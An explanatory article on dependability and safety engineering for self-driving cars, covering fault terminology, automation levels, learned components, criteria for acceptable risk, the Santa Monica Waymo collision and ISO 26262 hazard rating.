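# Dependability and safety engineering applied to self-driving cars

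## What dependability means and what a self-driving car consists of

Dependability is the ability of a system to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Engineers developed the idea for computers that people relied on in telephone exchanges, aircraft and nuclear plants. Safety engineering is the branch of that work concerned with injury and death. Self-driving cars need the same methods because their failures can kill, but the methods fit them poorly. The older methods assume that a programmer wrote the software's rules, while much of a self-driving car's software is trained on data. In a car without a driver, there is also nobody on board to correct a mistake.

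### Service, fault, error and failure

Most of the vocabulary of dependability comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which gathered definitions that a joint committee of computer scientists had begun to draw up in 1980. A system's *service* is its behaviour as perceived by its users, who may be people or other machines. Its *function* is what it is intended to do, and the *functional specification* describes that function. Service is correct as long as it carries out the function, and a *failure* is the event in which it stops doing so.

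An *error* is a wrong internal state that can lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the judged cause of an error. Suppose a car has a loose connector on a wheel-speed sensor. This fault is dormant until the car hits a pothole and the connector begins to drop pulses. The computer then stores a speed of 40 km/h while the car is doing 50, which is an error. The error may not cause a failure, because a second sensor may override the first or the car may be on an empty road with no reason to slow down. But if the computer uses the stored speed to time its braking for a stop line, at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it allows about 10 metres when the car needs 16. The car then stops about 6 metres past the line, which is a failure.

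The same chain applies at every scale. The wrong pulse count is a failure of the sensor but an external fault for the computer that receives it, so an analyst has to state which system's boundary the words refer to. The word "judged" also matters, because one investigator may blame the connector and another the decision to rely on a single sensor.

In the 2004 taxonomy, a service fails when it departs from its specification, and also when it follows a specification that did not adequately describe the function. The second case is particularly important for self-driving cars. Suppose a specification tells the car to yield to pedestrians on marked crossings, and the car drives into a man pushing a bicycle across the road between two crossings. The program did what the specification required, but under the taxonomy the car still failed, and the fault is in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues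 acknowledge that this definition has drawbacks, because people may recognise such a failure only by its consequences, and failures can be "subjective and disputable".

They also give two definitions of dependability. The older one is the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". Every system fails now and then, and this definition doesn't specify when trust should end. The newer one does, by setting an acceptable frequency and severity of failures.

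### Reliability, safety and the other attributes

Dependability has five attributes in this scheme. Availability is readiness to give correct service, and reliability is the continuity of that service. Safety means that the system causes no catastrophic harm to its users or surroundings. Integrity means that nothing has improperly altered the system, as a half-installed software update would. Maintainability is how easily people can repair and change the system. Security overlaps with dependability because it combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, and it also covers deliberate faults.

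A system can do well on one attribute of dependability and badly on another. Two hypothetical robotaxis, each scheduled to work 2,000 hours, illustrate this.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours ready and driving | 1,500 | 1,980 |
| Availability | 75% | 99% |
| Failures on the road | 30 | 2 |
| Mean hours between failures | 50 | 990 |
| Chance of an hour's trip without failure (constant failure rate) | 98.0% | 99.9% |
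| People hurt | 0 | 1 |

Car A has very sensitive self-checks, which keep it in the depot for a quarter of its schedule and make it stop unnecessarily at the kerb about once every 50 hours on the road. Car B almost never stops without reason, but in one of its two failures it ran a red light and hit somebody. B is more available and more reliable, but A has the better safety record. If the engineers keep making A's checks stricter, the car will eventually not move at all. A car that never leaves the depot is useless but harms nobody directly, whereas one that stops in the middle of a junction could block an ambulance. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that conflict, so designers have to trade one against the other.

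Vehicle researchers have mostly studied only safety. IFIP Working Group 10.4's *Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security*, a short programme paper from an international group of dependability specialists, asks which other measures vehicles need and raises the possibility that one error shared by many vehicles could cause gridlock. In the taxonomy's terms, this would be a loss of availability for a whole city, perhaps without any injuries.

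A dependability specification, written for each system, states how often and how badly the system may fail, given certain classes of fault and a certain environment. The taxonomy sets no such limits. IFIP Working Group 10.4 gives an example borrowed from aircraft practice, in which a car may have no more than 10⁻⁸ fatal crashes per hour, or one in 100 million hours of driving. People disagree about whether "safe" should mean staying under a numerical limit like this.

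Engineers have four means of reaching whatever limit they choose. Fault prevention keeps faults out through design rules and disciplined programming. Fault tolerance keeps the service going despite a fault, as a second brake circuit does. Fault removal covers testing and correction, and continues after the sale as maintenance. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to do. Avižienis and colleagues argue for combining all four because people carry them out, so none is perfect. They add that the tools engineers use to build and check a system must also be dependable. This is harder to achieve when the tools are themselves trained networks.

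### From the sensors to the wheels

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes it as turning a very large input into a very small output. A single two-megapixel colour image holds six million values, while the output is a steering angle and a command to accelerate or brake.

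In the classical design, the work between those ends runs in stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes in order. For example, a car might approach a parked delivery van with a cyclist beside it.

1. The sensors record the scene. Cameras read colours and signs, lidar measures shape and distance with laser pulses, and radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. Satellite positioning, wheel encoders and inertial sensors track the car's own movement.
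2. Localisation compares these readings with a map to work out where the car is.
3. Perception turns the readings into a list of objects: a van, stationary, 30 metres ahead; a bicycle, moving at 4 metres per second.
4. Prediction forecasts the next several seconds. The van will probably stay where it is, and the cyclist will swing out around it.
5. Planning picks a path and a speed that leave the cyclist room.
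6. Control converts the plan into commands for the actuators, the motors and valves that work the steering, throttle and brakes.

The map in step 2 can be far more detailed than a navigation map. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo describes its high-definition maps as a kind of memory that the car treats as one more input, most useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Maps can be out of date, so Waymo updates its own continuously.

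The system also extends beyond the vehicle. Companies employ remote staff who watch the cars and help when one gets stuck. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that operators could observe the vehicles and potentially intervene during Tesla's 2025 pilot in Austin, Texas. The practice is common enough that SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists new terms for remote support among the changes to the industry's taxonomy. The effect on dependability depends largely on what the remote person does. A car can wait for someone to confirm that a lane is closed, but if someone steers it from a distance, the radio link and that person's reaction time become part of the control system and can introduce faults of their own.

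### Levels and the operational design domain

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels. Level 0 has no driving automation. At levels 1 and 2, the system controls steering, speed or both while a person supervises. At levels 3 to 5, it performs the whole driving task while engaged. A person must still take over at level 3 when the system prompts them to. At level 4, nobody needs to take over within the conditions the system is built for, and at level 5 those conditions cover practically everything a human driver could manage. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on a side street and level 3 on a motorway.

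An automation level defines the roles of the driver and the software, but not how well they perform them. A level 2 driver who is staring at a phone still has the role of driver. In the 2004 taxonomy, the supervising driver is a means of fault tolerance, because the driver can brake when the software makes an error and so prevent a failure. Tesla uses its Full Self-Driving software both in private cars under a driver's supervision and in robotaxis. Without a driver, the car needs another way to handle errors that the driver would have corrected by braking.

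The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed a feature. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes it as when and where the feature should function. A domain might be the mapped streets of a city centre, up to 60 km/h, by day and night, without snow. Waymo began its Austin service inside a fixed boundary and widened it as it gathered data on how the cars performed in local traffic. The domain serves as what the 2004 taxonomy calls the description of the use environment, which can itself contain faults of omission. An engineer who excludes snow, for example, still has to decide whether to exclude slush and what the car should do if snow starts during a trip.

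### Which parts are learned

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Learned components are most common in perception, because nobody has managed to write rules that pick out a pedestrian from six million colour values. Cheng and colleagues also find them in prediction, and sometimes in decision-making, wherever a precise specification is hard to write. Control can use older methods, including feedback formulas that engineers can analyse on paper.

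Engineers can also merge stages. A network can translate images directly into a few quantities that a conventional planner needs, such as the distance to the car ahead, or it can start from a finished list of objects and learn both prediction and planning. At the extreme, a single network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration commands. NVIDIA showed in 2016 that a network could steer from camera images alone, though only in fairly simple highway driving. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's driving software, from 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network from camera to actuator.

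Nebot and Berrio Perez describe training such end-to-end systems in two phases. In the first, the network learns to predict what human drivers did with the wheel and pedals in recorded traffic. This produces competent driving in common situations but weak driving in rare ones, for which there are few recordings. In the second, the network practises on difficult, often simulated cases and receives rewards for safety margins, smoothness and a reduced need for intervention. Nebot and Berrio Perez think this can take a system beyond human skill, but they call the operational evidence early and name the design of the rewards and the realism of the simulation as limits.

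"End-to-end" is now used loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, applies it to systems that keep an internal structure but train the parts together around the final driving behaviour. Waymo's design roughly fits this description. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a slower model, trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder then predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's trajectory. Training signals flow through the whole chain, but the system still produces explicit objects and road layouts as intermediate results. These are useful to a safety engineer because a second program can check them before an error becomes a failure.

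Waymo has a separate onboard program that tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and it rejects designs that go directly from pixels to steering as a "black box". But Waymo also calls this checking layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. Engineers can write down and review a physical limit, but any learned parts of the checker share the weaknesses of what it checks, and Waymo does not state how much of it is learned. The simulator in which the driving software trains and the "Critic" that grades it raise similar questions, because both derive from the same underlying model as the driving software. Waymo presents this common origin as a strength.

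### What a learned component lacks

Classical methods assume that somebody has completely specified a component before anyone builds it. ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in car electronics, makes this assumption, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) begins its critique there. It argues that developers turn to machine learning precisely where they cannot write a specification, and that a training set is not an adequate substitute for one. A thousand labelled photographs of pedestrians show what some pedestrians look like, but not what counts as a pedestrian or what the network should do with a child in a cardboard robot costume. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a wider form of the problem, in which safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and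 unspoken expectations. It proposes that language models draft formal requirements from these sources and that people and consistency checks validate the drafts.

A neural network also lacks readable logic. A reviewer can follow a written braking rule line by line and trace each line to the requirement behind it. A network contains only numbers, up to trillions in the largest models according to Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) in *What's Really Different with AI?*, and no single number has a meaning that a reviewer could approve. Aviation, where the target for large aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, faces the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) tries to address it by examining the internal features that a landing network computes between image and answer, but treats the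 monitoring of those features as a remaining gap.

An engineer also can't inspect a network's behaviour case by case and reason from one case to its neighbours. Networks are highly nonlinear, and Nolte and colleagues point out that a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal. Engineers therefore have to rely on statistics. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 10,000 test pedestrians, a rate of 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12% to 0.31%. At ten images a second, a person in view for five seconds appears in 50 images. The detector would practically never miss all 50 if the misses were independent, but something that hides a person in one image, such as an odd posture or an unusual coat, tends to hide the same person in the next. A detector that consistently overlooks one pedestrian in 10,000 gives those people no protection, even though they add only 0.01 percentage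 points to the overall miss rate.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives further reasons to distrust even a neural network's average performance. Training covers only some of the inputs a car will meet on the road, and the network may learn accidental details of its training set. Retraining can also produce a different solution, so engineers cannot assume that the new network behaves like the old one in cases they have not retested.

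Nolte and colleagues nevertheless object to blaming everything on machine learning. Traditional development follows a V, with engineers refining requirements step by step down one side and testing against them up the other. Philip Koopman, a researcher on autonomous-vehicle safety, has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee". Nolte and colleagues reply that the open world causes much of the problem. In their example, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, but the specification never mentioned that parked cars can hide people. A planner written entirely by hand would also drive past those cars too fast. The objection is sound as far as it goes, and the example is a concrete case of the specification fault of 2004. Once engineers notice the omission, though, they can add a rule about hidden areas to a hand-written planner and check the rule by reading it. With a learned planner,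 they have to add labelled examples of hidden areas, retrain it and measure whether its behaviour changed.

### The order of the work

Safety engineers usually work on a self-driving car in the following order. They decide how much risk is acceptable, then identify hazards and rate them, using ISO 26262 for malfunctions and its companion ISO 21448 for dangerous behaviour that occurs when nothing is broken. They trace each dangerous manoeuvre to its possible causes and design the car to stay safe when a part fails. They then collect measurements from tests and road driving for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe. After release, they have to find and fix the problems that these steps missed.

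## Deciding what counts as safe enough

Engineers can't remove every risk from a car, so they need a criterion for when to stop reducing it. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts". The standard doesn't name those concepts or set a numerical limit on risk. Anyone assessing a self-driving car therefore has to choose a more specific criterion, and that choice can determine whether the car passes.

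### Unreasonable risks and practicable precautions

According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), car makers usually apply the ISO definition by listing the hazards, reducing each one until its risk is no longer unreasonable, and then calling the car safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks. If engineers accept 200 separate hazards, each at one injury per 100 million miles, together they allow two injuries per million miles. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, limits the risk of the whole vehicle and strongly recommends adding up the individual risks.

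Working hazard by hazard lets engineers start before the car has driven a mile, and it lets regulators act on a single defect. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for crashes or incidents with a common feature and can require a recall. According to Koopman and Widen, it has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall record in these decisions. In November 2026, it opened a query into one behaviour of Waymo's cars, which had kept passing stopped school buses after a software repair (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

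But a car can be dangerous without any such defect. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Crashes would probably rise, because young drivers miss warning signs and trust their reflexes too much, but investigators might find no specific defect to recall.

British safety law uses an older principle, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose an extra radar costs €300 per car and would prevent six serious injuries over the life of 10,000 cars, or €500,000 per injury prevented. If the assessor values preventing a serious injury at €250,000, the cost is twice the benefit. That is probably not grossly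 disproportionate, so the maker should fit the radar. At €3,000 per car, the cost would be twenty times the benefit, and the maker could reasonably refuse. Under this principle, a maker may have to improve a car that already meets some limit. But applying it requires both a forecast of injuries and a monetary value for them, and the forecast is the harder of the two for a new kind of car.

### Comparisons with human drivers

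Railway engineers in France have long required a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. A German government ethics commission applied a similar idea to self-driving cars in 2017. Its second rule, quoted in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), permits licensing only if automation promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks. Its third rule accepts risks that technology cannot avoid, as long as the balance stays positive. The commission also wanted to minimise risk to vulnerable road users and prohibited software from choosing victims by their personal characteristics, but the car industry has mostly adopted the balance of risks.

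Positive risk balance is easy to explain and covers all harm, whatever its cause, but it doesn't specify how much safer than human drivers the cars should be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report in which Kalra and Groves argued for releasing cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. They also cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, in which four to five times as safe was tolerable and a hundred times as safe was broadly acceptable. Some advocates think that releasing cars that are less safe than human drivers for a few years could be justified if it brings forward a much safer technology. Koopman and Widen object that this exposes today's road users to extra danger for a benefit that may never arrive and would go to other people.

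The United Nations rules of June 2026 use a different comparison. The January draft required systems to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) reported the adopted standard as that of a "competent human driver". Unlike the average driver, a competent and careful driver is never drunk, tired or on the phone. An assessor can also apply this criterion to a single event by working out what such a driver would have done in the same situation, whereas one crash is almost no evidence of whether a system achieves a positive risk balance. But nobody can look up the careful driver's record, so someone has to define how that driver would behave.

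### From a crash rate to a target

Suppose human drivers in a region have 300 injury crashes over 100 million miles, or 3 per million miles. A self-driving fleet would then have a positive risk balance against the average driver if it had fewer than 3 injury crashes per million miles, or fewer than 60 a year if it drove 20 million miles a year.

Suppose that drunk drivers covered 2 million of those miles and had 36 of the crashes. Without them, 264 crashes remain over 98 million miles, and the target falls to 2.69 crashes per million miles. If sober but distracted drivers covered another 18 million miles and had 84 crashes, the sober and attentive drivers had 180 crashes in 80 million miles, a rate of 2.25.

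Road type has a larger effect. Koopman and Widen report that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times as high on highways outside the interstate system as on the turnpike, the state's safest type of road. Suppose that injury crashes differ by the same factor, with 1 per million miles on motorways and 5 on other roads, and that people split their driving equally between the two. If alcohol and distraction raise the rate by the same proportion everywhere, the targets are as follows.

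| Comparison driver | Half motorway, half other roads | 10% motorway | 90% motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.00 | 4.60 | 1.40 |
| Sober | 2.69 | 4.13 | 1.26 |
| Sober and attentive | 2.25 | 3.45 | 1.05 |

*Injury crashes per million miles, from assumed figures.*

A car with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles would meet all three targets if it drove mostly in the city, but none if it drove mostly on motorways. With the even mix, it would beat the average and the sober driver but not the attentive one. Real comparisons also vary by place. Waymo reports 81% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark overall, but 62% fewer in Los Angeles and 89% fewer in San Francisco.

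Which human drivers to compare a self-driving car with depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. A forecast of how many injuries robotaxis will prevent should include drunk drivers, to the extent that robotaxis replace their trips, but there is good reason to leave them out when deciding whether to license a self-driving car, because the law doesn't allow drunk people to drive either.

A Waymo simulation, described by The Robot Report, shows how much a stricter comparison can matter. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a human driver with either its own software or a model of a human who always pays attention. The software prevented 75% of the collisions that really happened, and the attentive model prevented 62%. Compared with the attentive model, the software reduced collisions by about a third, from 38 to 25 in every 100.

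The vehicle itself can also distort the comparison. Suppose ordinary cars have 3 injury crashes per million miles, and a new car with automatic emergency braking has 2.4 when a person drives it and 2.7 when a computer does. Its maker can truthfully claim a 10% improvement over ordinary traffic, although the computer drives the car less safely than a person would. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite a 2023 analysis in which Goodall estimated that early adopters of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although their cars were still much safer than the US average.

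### What a net rate leaves out

Koopman and Widen think even a perfectly fair comparison would be too narrow. Much of their evidence comes from San Francisco, where emergency services reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later reported 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents had injured someone. Often, a robotaxi had stopped because it met a situation it couldn't handle, and a fire crew had to deal with the stationary car. Stopping lowers the car's crash risk but could raise the risk for people waiting for help. Eleven of the 74 incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country.

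Such failures can also affect many cars at once. A concert overloaded the mobile network in one part of the city and stranded robotaxis on a street in another. Koopman and Widen asked what a power cut would do to a fleet. In December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets during a large power outage in San Francisco and the company temporarily suspended its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

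Tesla's rolling stops are a different kind of problem because the engineers intended them. Tesla programmed its driving software to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and a recall followed. Koopman and Widen imagine a study that finds fewer rear-end collisions when cars roll through. Rolling stops might then lower the net crash rate, but the company would still be programming its cars to break traffic law, and would probably be liable if a car hit a pedestrian its sensors missed.

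They trace these incidents to four gaps in the usual definitions of safety, all of them matters that a human driver used to handle.

ISO 21448 provides for finding new hazards after release, but it relies on developers finding enough of them beforehand to make the risk reasonable. If the open world contains thousands of different hazards that each occur very rarely, a large share of the total risk may remain undiscovered when the cars go on sale.

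A driverless car must also enforce its own operating limits. A pilot can decide not to take off in a storm, but a car without a driver has to recognise when it has left its operational design domain. This is particularly difficult for a learned component. If its training images contained few people in yellow clothing, it may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and the system may not detect anything unusual.

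Robotaxis also operate within what Koopman and Widen call an ad hoc system of systems, the mixture of traffic, fire engines, roadworks and telephone networks that nobody designed as a whole. A person who sees a burning building a few blocks ahead might take another street, while a robotaxi that continues may add to the congestion without hitting anything. Because no car maker can analyse a whole city, Koopman and Widen suggest simple rules for such cases, such as leaving the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, or avoiding a road where another robotaxi has just got stuck.

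Legal and ethical limits are the remaining gap. Some forbid an action even when it would reduce expected harm, as with the rolling stops.

Koopman and Widen therefore redefine safety as meeting a set of constraints. A safety constraint is any limit on risk, or on another aspect of the system, that comes from the requirements of the people the system affects. A system is acceptable when a safety case shows that it meets every constraint. They also broaden risk to include patterns of losses as well as single losses, and a loss can be an event such as blocking a fire engine. Absence of unreasonable risk and positive risk balance remain as two constraints among others. Koopman's later list adds driving as defensively as a competent commercial driver, obeying traffic law unless there is a good reason not to, and not substantially increasing risk for any identifiable group.

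"Unreasonable risk" is arguably flexible enough to cover all this already. Koopman and Widen reply that companies that want to comply cheaply will choose the cheapest interpretation of a flexible definition. That seems right, but it is a stronger reason to write the constraints down than to change what "safety" means.

### When total deaths halve and pedestrian deaths double

Koopman and Widen imagine road deaths falling by half while pedestrian deaths double. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, including roughly 7,500 pedestrians. In this scenario, it would have 20,000, including 15,000 pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 32,500 to 5,000.

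The cars easily pass the test of positive risk balance. Under the ISO definition, they pass unless society judges the new danger to pedestrians unacceptable, and a regulator that works through recalls would also have to find a defect behind that danger. The cars fail under a constraint against shifting risk to a vulnerable group. But keeping them off the road would prevent 7,500 pedestrian deaths a year while allowing 27,500 other deaths. Koopman and Widen write only that some stakeholders would find the outcome "problematic", which is true but doesn't show that a ban would be right.

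In the hypothetical, the cars cannot be fixed, which makes the constraint unusually hard to defend. In practice, engineers might be able to make the cars slow down around pedestrians, and the constraint would then only delay their release. Even so, if the cars would save a net 20,000 lives a year, a three-month delay would mean about 5,000 more deaths. Releasing the cars first and fixing them later would save more lives, provided the fix came just as quickly. A defender of the constraint can doubt that it would come as quickly, since a company already collecting fares has less reason to hurry. A defender can also object that pedestrians never agreed to bear a risk so that car passengers could be safer.

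Koopman accepts that his approach may at first save "potentially not-quite-as-many lives". He justifies this partly on practical grounds. People who see robotaxis killing children on crossings will not be reassured by a lower national death toll, he argues, and the technology cannot save lives if the public rejects it. This prediction about public opinion could be wrong. He also limits the constraints by treating them as thresholds, so once a car meets them all, nobody should hold it back in search of perfection.

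Koopman objects to a single weighted score because it allows safety gains for one group to offset added risk to another. With a set of constraints, too much risk to any one group can be enough to reject a system, but someone still has to set the thresholds. "No substantial increase" in pedestrian risk means little until someone decides whether 2% or 20% is substantial. Koopman's list also includes a limit on the transport system as a whole, so that cheap robotaxis don't cause more deaths by adding traffic or drawing people away from buses and trains. A reader of his essay replied that new trips have value to the people who take them, and that society would not accept a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways even though it would also reduce crashes.

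### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the federal accident investigators' preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went quickly between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed into the Waymo's path. The car braked but hit her with its right front corner. She reported minor injuries.

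Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are correct, the car struck her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model or publish its calculation, and the NTSB's account gives no impact speed.

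The comparison gives the human driver the same approach speed as the car. Koopman disputes this assumption, telling Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the confusion of school drop-off beforehand or taken a different route. Waymo's own speeds allow a rough estimate of how much that could matter. If the car and the modelled human both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the difference between their impact speeds of 6 and 14 mph means that the car began braking about 0.3 seconds sooner. With the modelled human's reaction time and distance to the girl, a driver approaching at 15 mph would hit her at 10 or 11 mph, and one approaching at 12 mph would stop just short of her. On these assumptions, driving 5 mph slower would have helped more than the computer's faster reaction did.

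A speed of 12 mph is easy to recommend in hindsight. The car was already 8 mph below the limit, and a driver who expected a child behind every parked vehicle would crawl through much of any city. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones while many people do not, and that a faster car would have done far more harm. An average driver might well have been going faster than 17 mph, but the draft UN wording was "competent and careful", and careful drivers usually slow down before a danger is visible.

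Some models of human driving leave out what drivers do before they can see a conflict. Koopman notes that an earlier Waymo model of an attentive driver covers only the response afterwards. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a new model, which it describes as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver" in avoiding collisions. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind it; four of the seven authors work at Waymo. A 2025 preprint of the same research, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, describes a model that reproduces how people choose a manoeuvre and time their reactions when a collision threatens. That model builds on earlier work about how drivers handle hidden areas. A similar one could therefore probably estimate how fast a careful person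 would approach a queue of cars outside a school, but someone would still have to decide how much caution to require.

People in the city disagreed about the collision as well. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported both calls to suspend the service and support for Waymo from local advocates. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wants Waymo to release its video so others can see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

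NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's own investigation, makes the approach a central question. Investigators are to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and places the girl behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign. The difference could matter, because double-parked vehicles at a school are a clearer sign than waiting traffic that children may step out. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March, and press coverage in November mentioned NHTSA's investigation without reporting a result.

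## Finding and rating the hazards

After choosing a criterion for acceptable risk, engineers list the ways the car could hurt somebody and decide how much effort each one deserves. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, calls this step hazard analysis and risk assessment. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, followed in 2022.

### From the item to the integrity level

Engineers begin the analysis by defining the *item*, the system under examination. They write down what it does, what it connects to and where it operates. Koopman and Widen treat the whole vehicle and its remote support as the item, although the standard's wording allows other choices.

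A mistake in the definition affects everything built on it. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) analyses driverless delivery vans that follow directions from sensors and computers installed in a depot. Each van has to stop if it loses contact for more than 3 seconds. At 15 mph, a van covers 20 metres in that time, so it could travel twice the range of its own sensors before it began to stop. The paper bases the 3-second limit on an incorrect distance of 10 metres, which is the sensors' range.

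The next step is to list malfunctions, usually by applying guide words to each function. Pandey and colleagues used four: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For the function "keep out of closed lanes", loss of function means the car ignores closures. More than intended means it treats open lanes as closed and stops in traffic. Less than intended might mean it recognises cones but not barriers, and intermittent might mean it sees the cones and then loses them.

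A malfunction is more dangerous in some places than in others, so analysts combine each malfunction with different driving situations. They call each dangerous combination a *hazardous event* and rate it on three scales.

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in the situation, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
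- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% of them could, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than that.

The standard has a table that converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must guard against the hazard. Adding the digits in the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest grade, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, means QM ("quality management"), for which the maker's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

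How likely the malfunction is plays no part in the rating. The ASIL determines how unlikely the engineers have to make it.

Suppose a driverless car enters a closed freeway lane where a road crew is working. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars that could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. At 60 mph, a car covers 50 metres in 1.9 seconds. A worker who notices the car at that distance and takes 1.5 seconds to react has 0.4 seconds left, enough to move about a metre. The severity is S3 and the controllability is C3, so the ASIL depends only on exposure.

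| Exposure | How often the car meets the situation | ASIL at S3 and C3 |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Less than once a year | A |
| E2 | A few times a year | B |
| E3 | Once a month or more | C |
| E4 | On almost every trip | D |

The analysts then write a *safety goal*, such as "the car must not enter a closed lane", and give it the ASIL of the event. At ASIL D, the standard requires its strictest methods of design, review and testing, and random hardware failures must violate the goal less than once in 100 million hours. At ASIL B, the recommended limit is once in 10 million hours.

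### Exposure depends on where the fleet goes

The frequencies in the table describe ordinary drivers. Suppose that one trip in 200 in a city passes a closed freeway lane with workers in it. A driver who makes 900 trips a year encounters this four or five times, which is E2. A robotaxi that makes 25 trips a day encounters it about 46 times a year, which is E3. If the operator then assigns the robotaxi to night airport runs along a freeway that is being rebuilt, it encounters the situation on almost every trip. This greater exposure raises the goal from ASIL B to ASIL D, even though the car is the same.

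The maker has to set the ASIL long before the operator plans such routes. It can design for the most demanding use it can foresee, which costs more, or design for ordinary use and exclude the rebuilt freeway from the operational design domain. If it excludes the freeway, somebody has to keep the cars off it every night.

ISO 26262 also tells analysts to ignore how many vehicles carry the item. A fleet of 4,000 such robotaxis would pass 184,000 crewed closures a year. If the cars handled 99.99% of them correctly, they would still make about 18 mistakes a year, but the rating would be the same as for a single car.

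The depot vans show how much an operator can change by controlling speed and access. Pandey and colleagues rated the same goals under three sets of conditions.

| Safety goal | Under 10 mph, people kept out | 10–25 mph, people kept out | 10–25 mph, people free to walk in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| Van limits its speed and acceleration | A | A | C |
| Van detects obstacles itself | QM | QM | B |
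| Radio link stays up | QM | QM | A |

One recommendation is to start with slow vans in a depot that keeps pedestrians out, and to allow higher speeds and free access only after validating the equipment. A robotaxi company can start on slower streets, but it cannot keep pedestrians out of a city.

### Controllability without a driver

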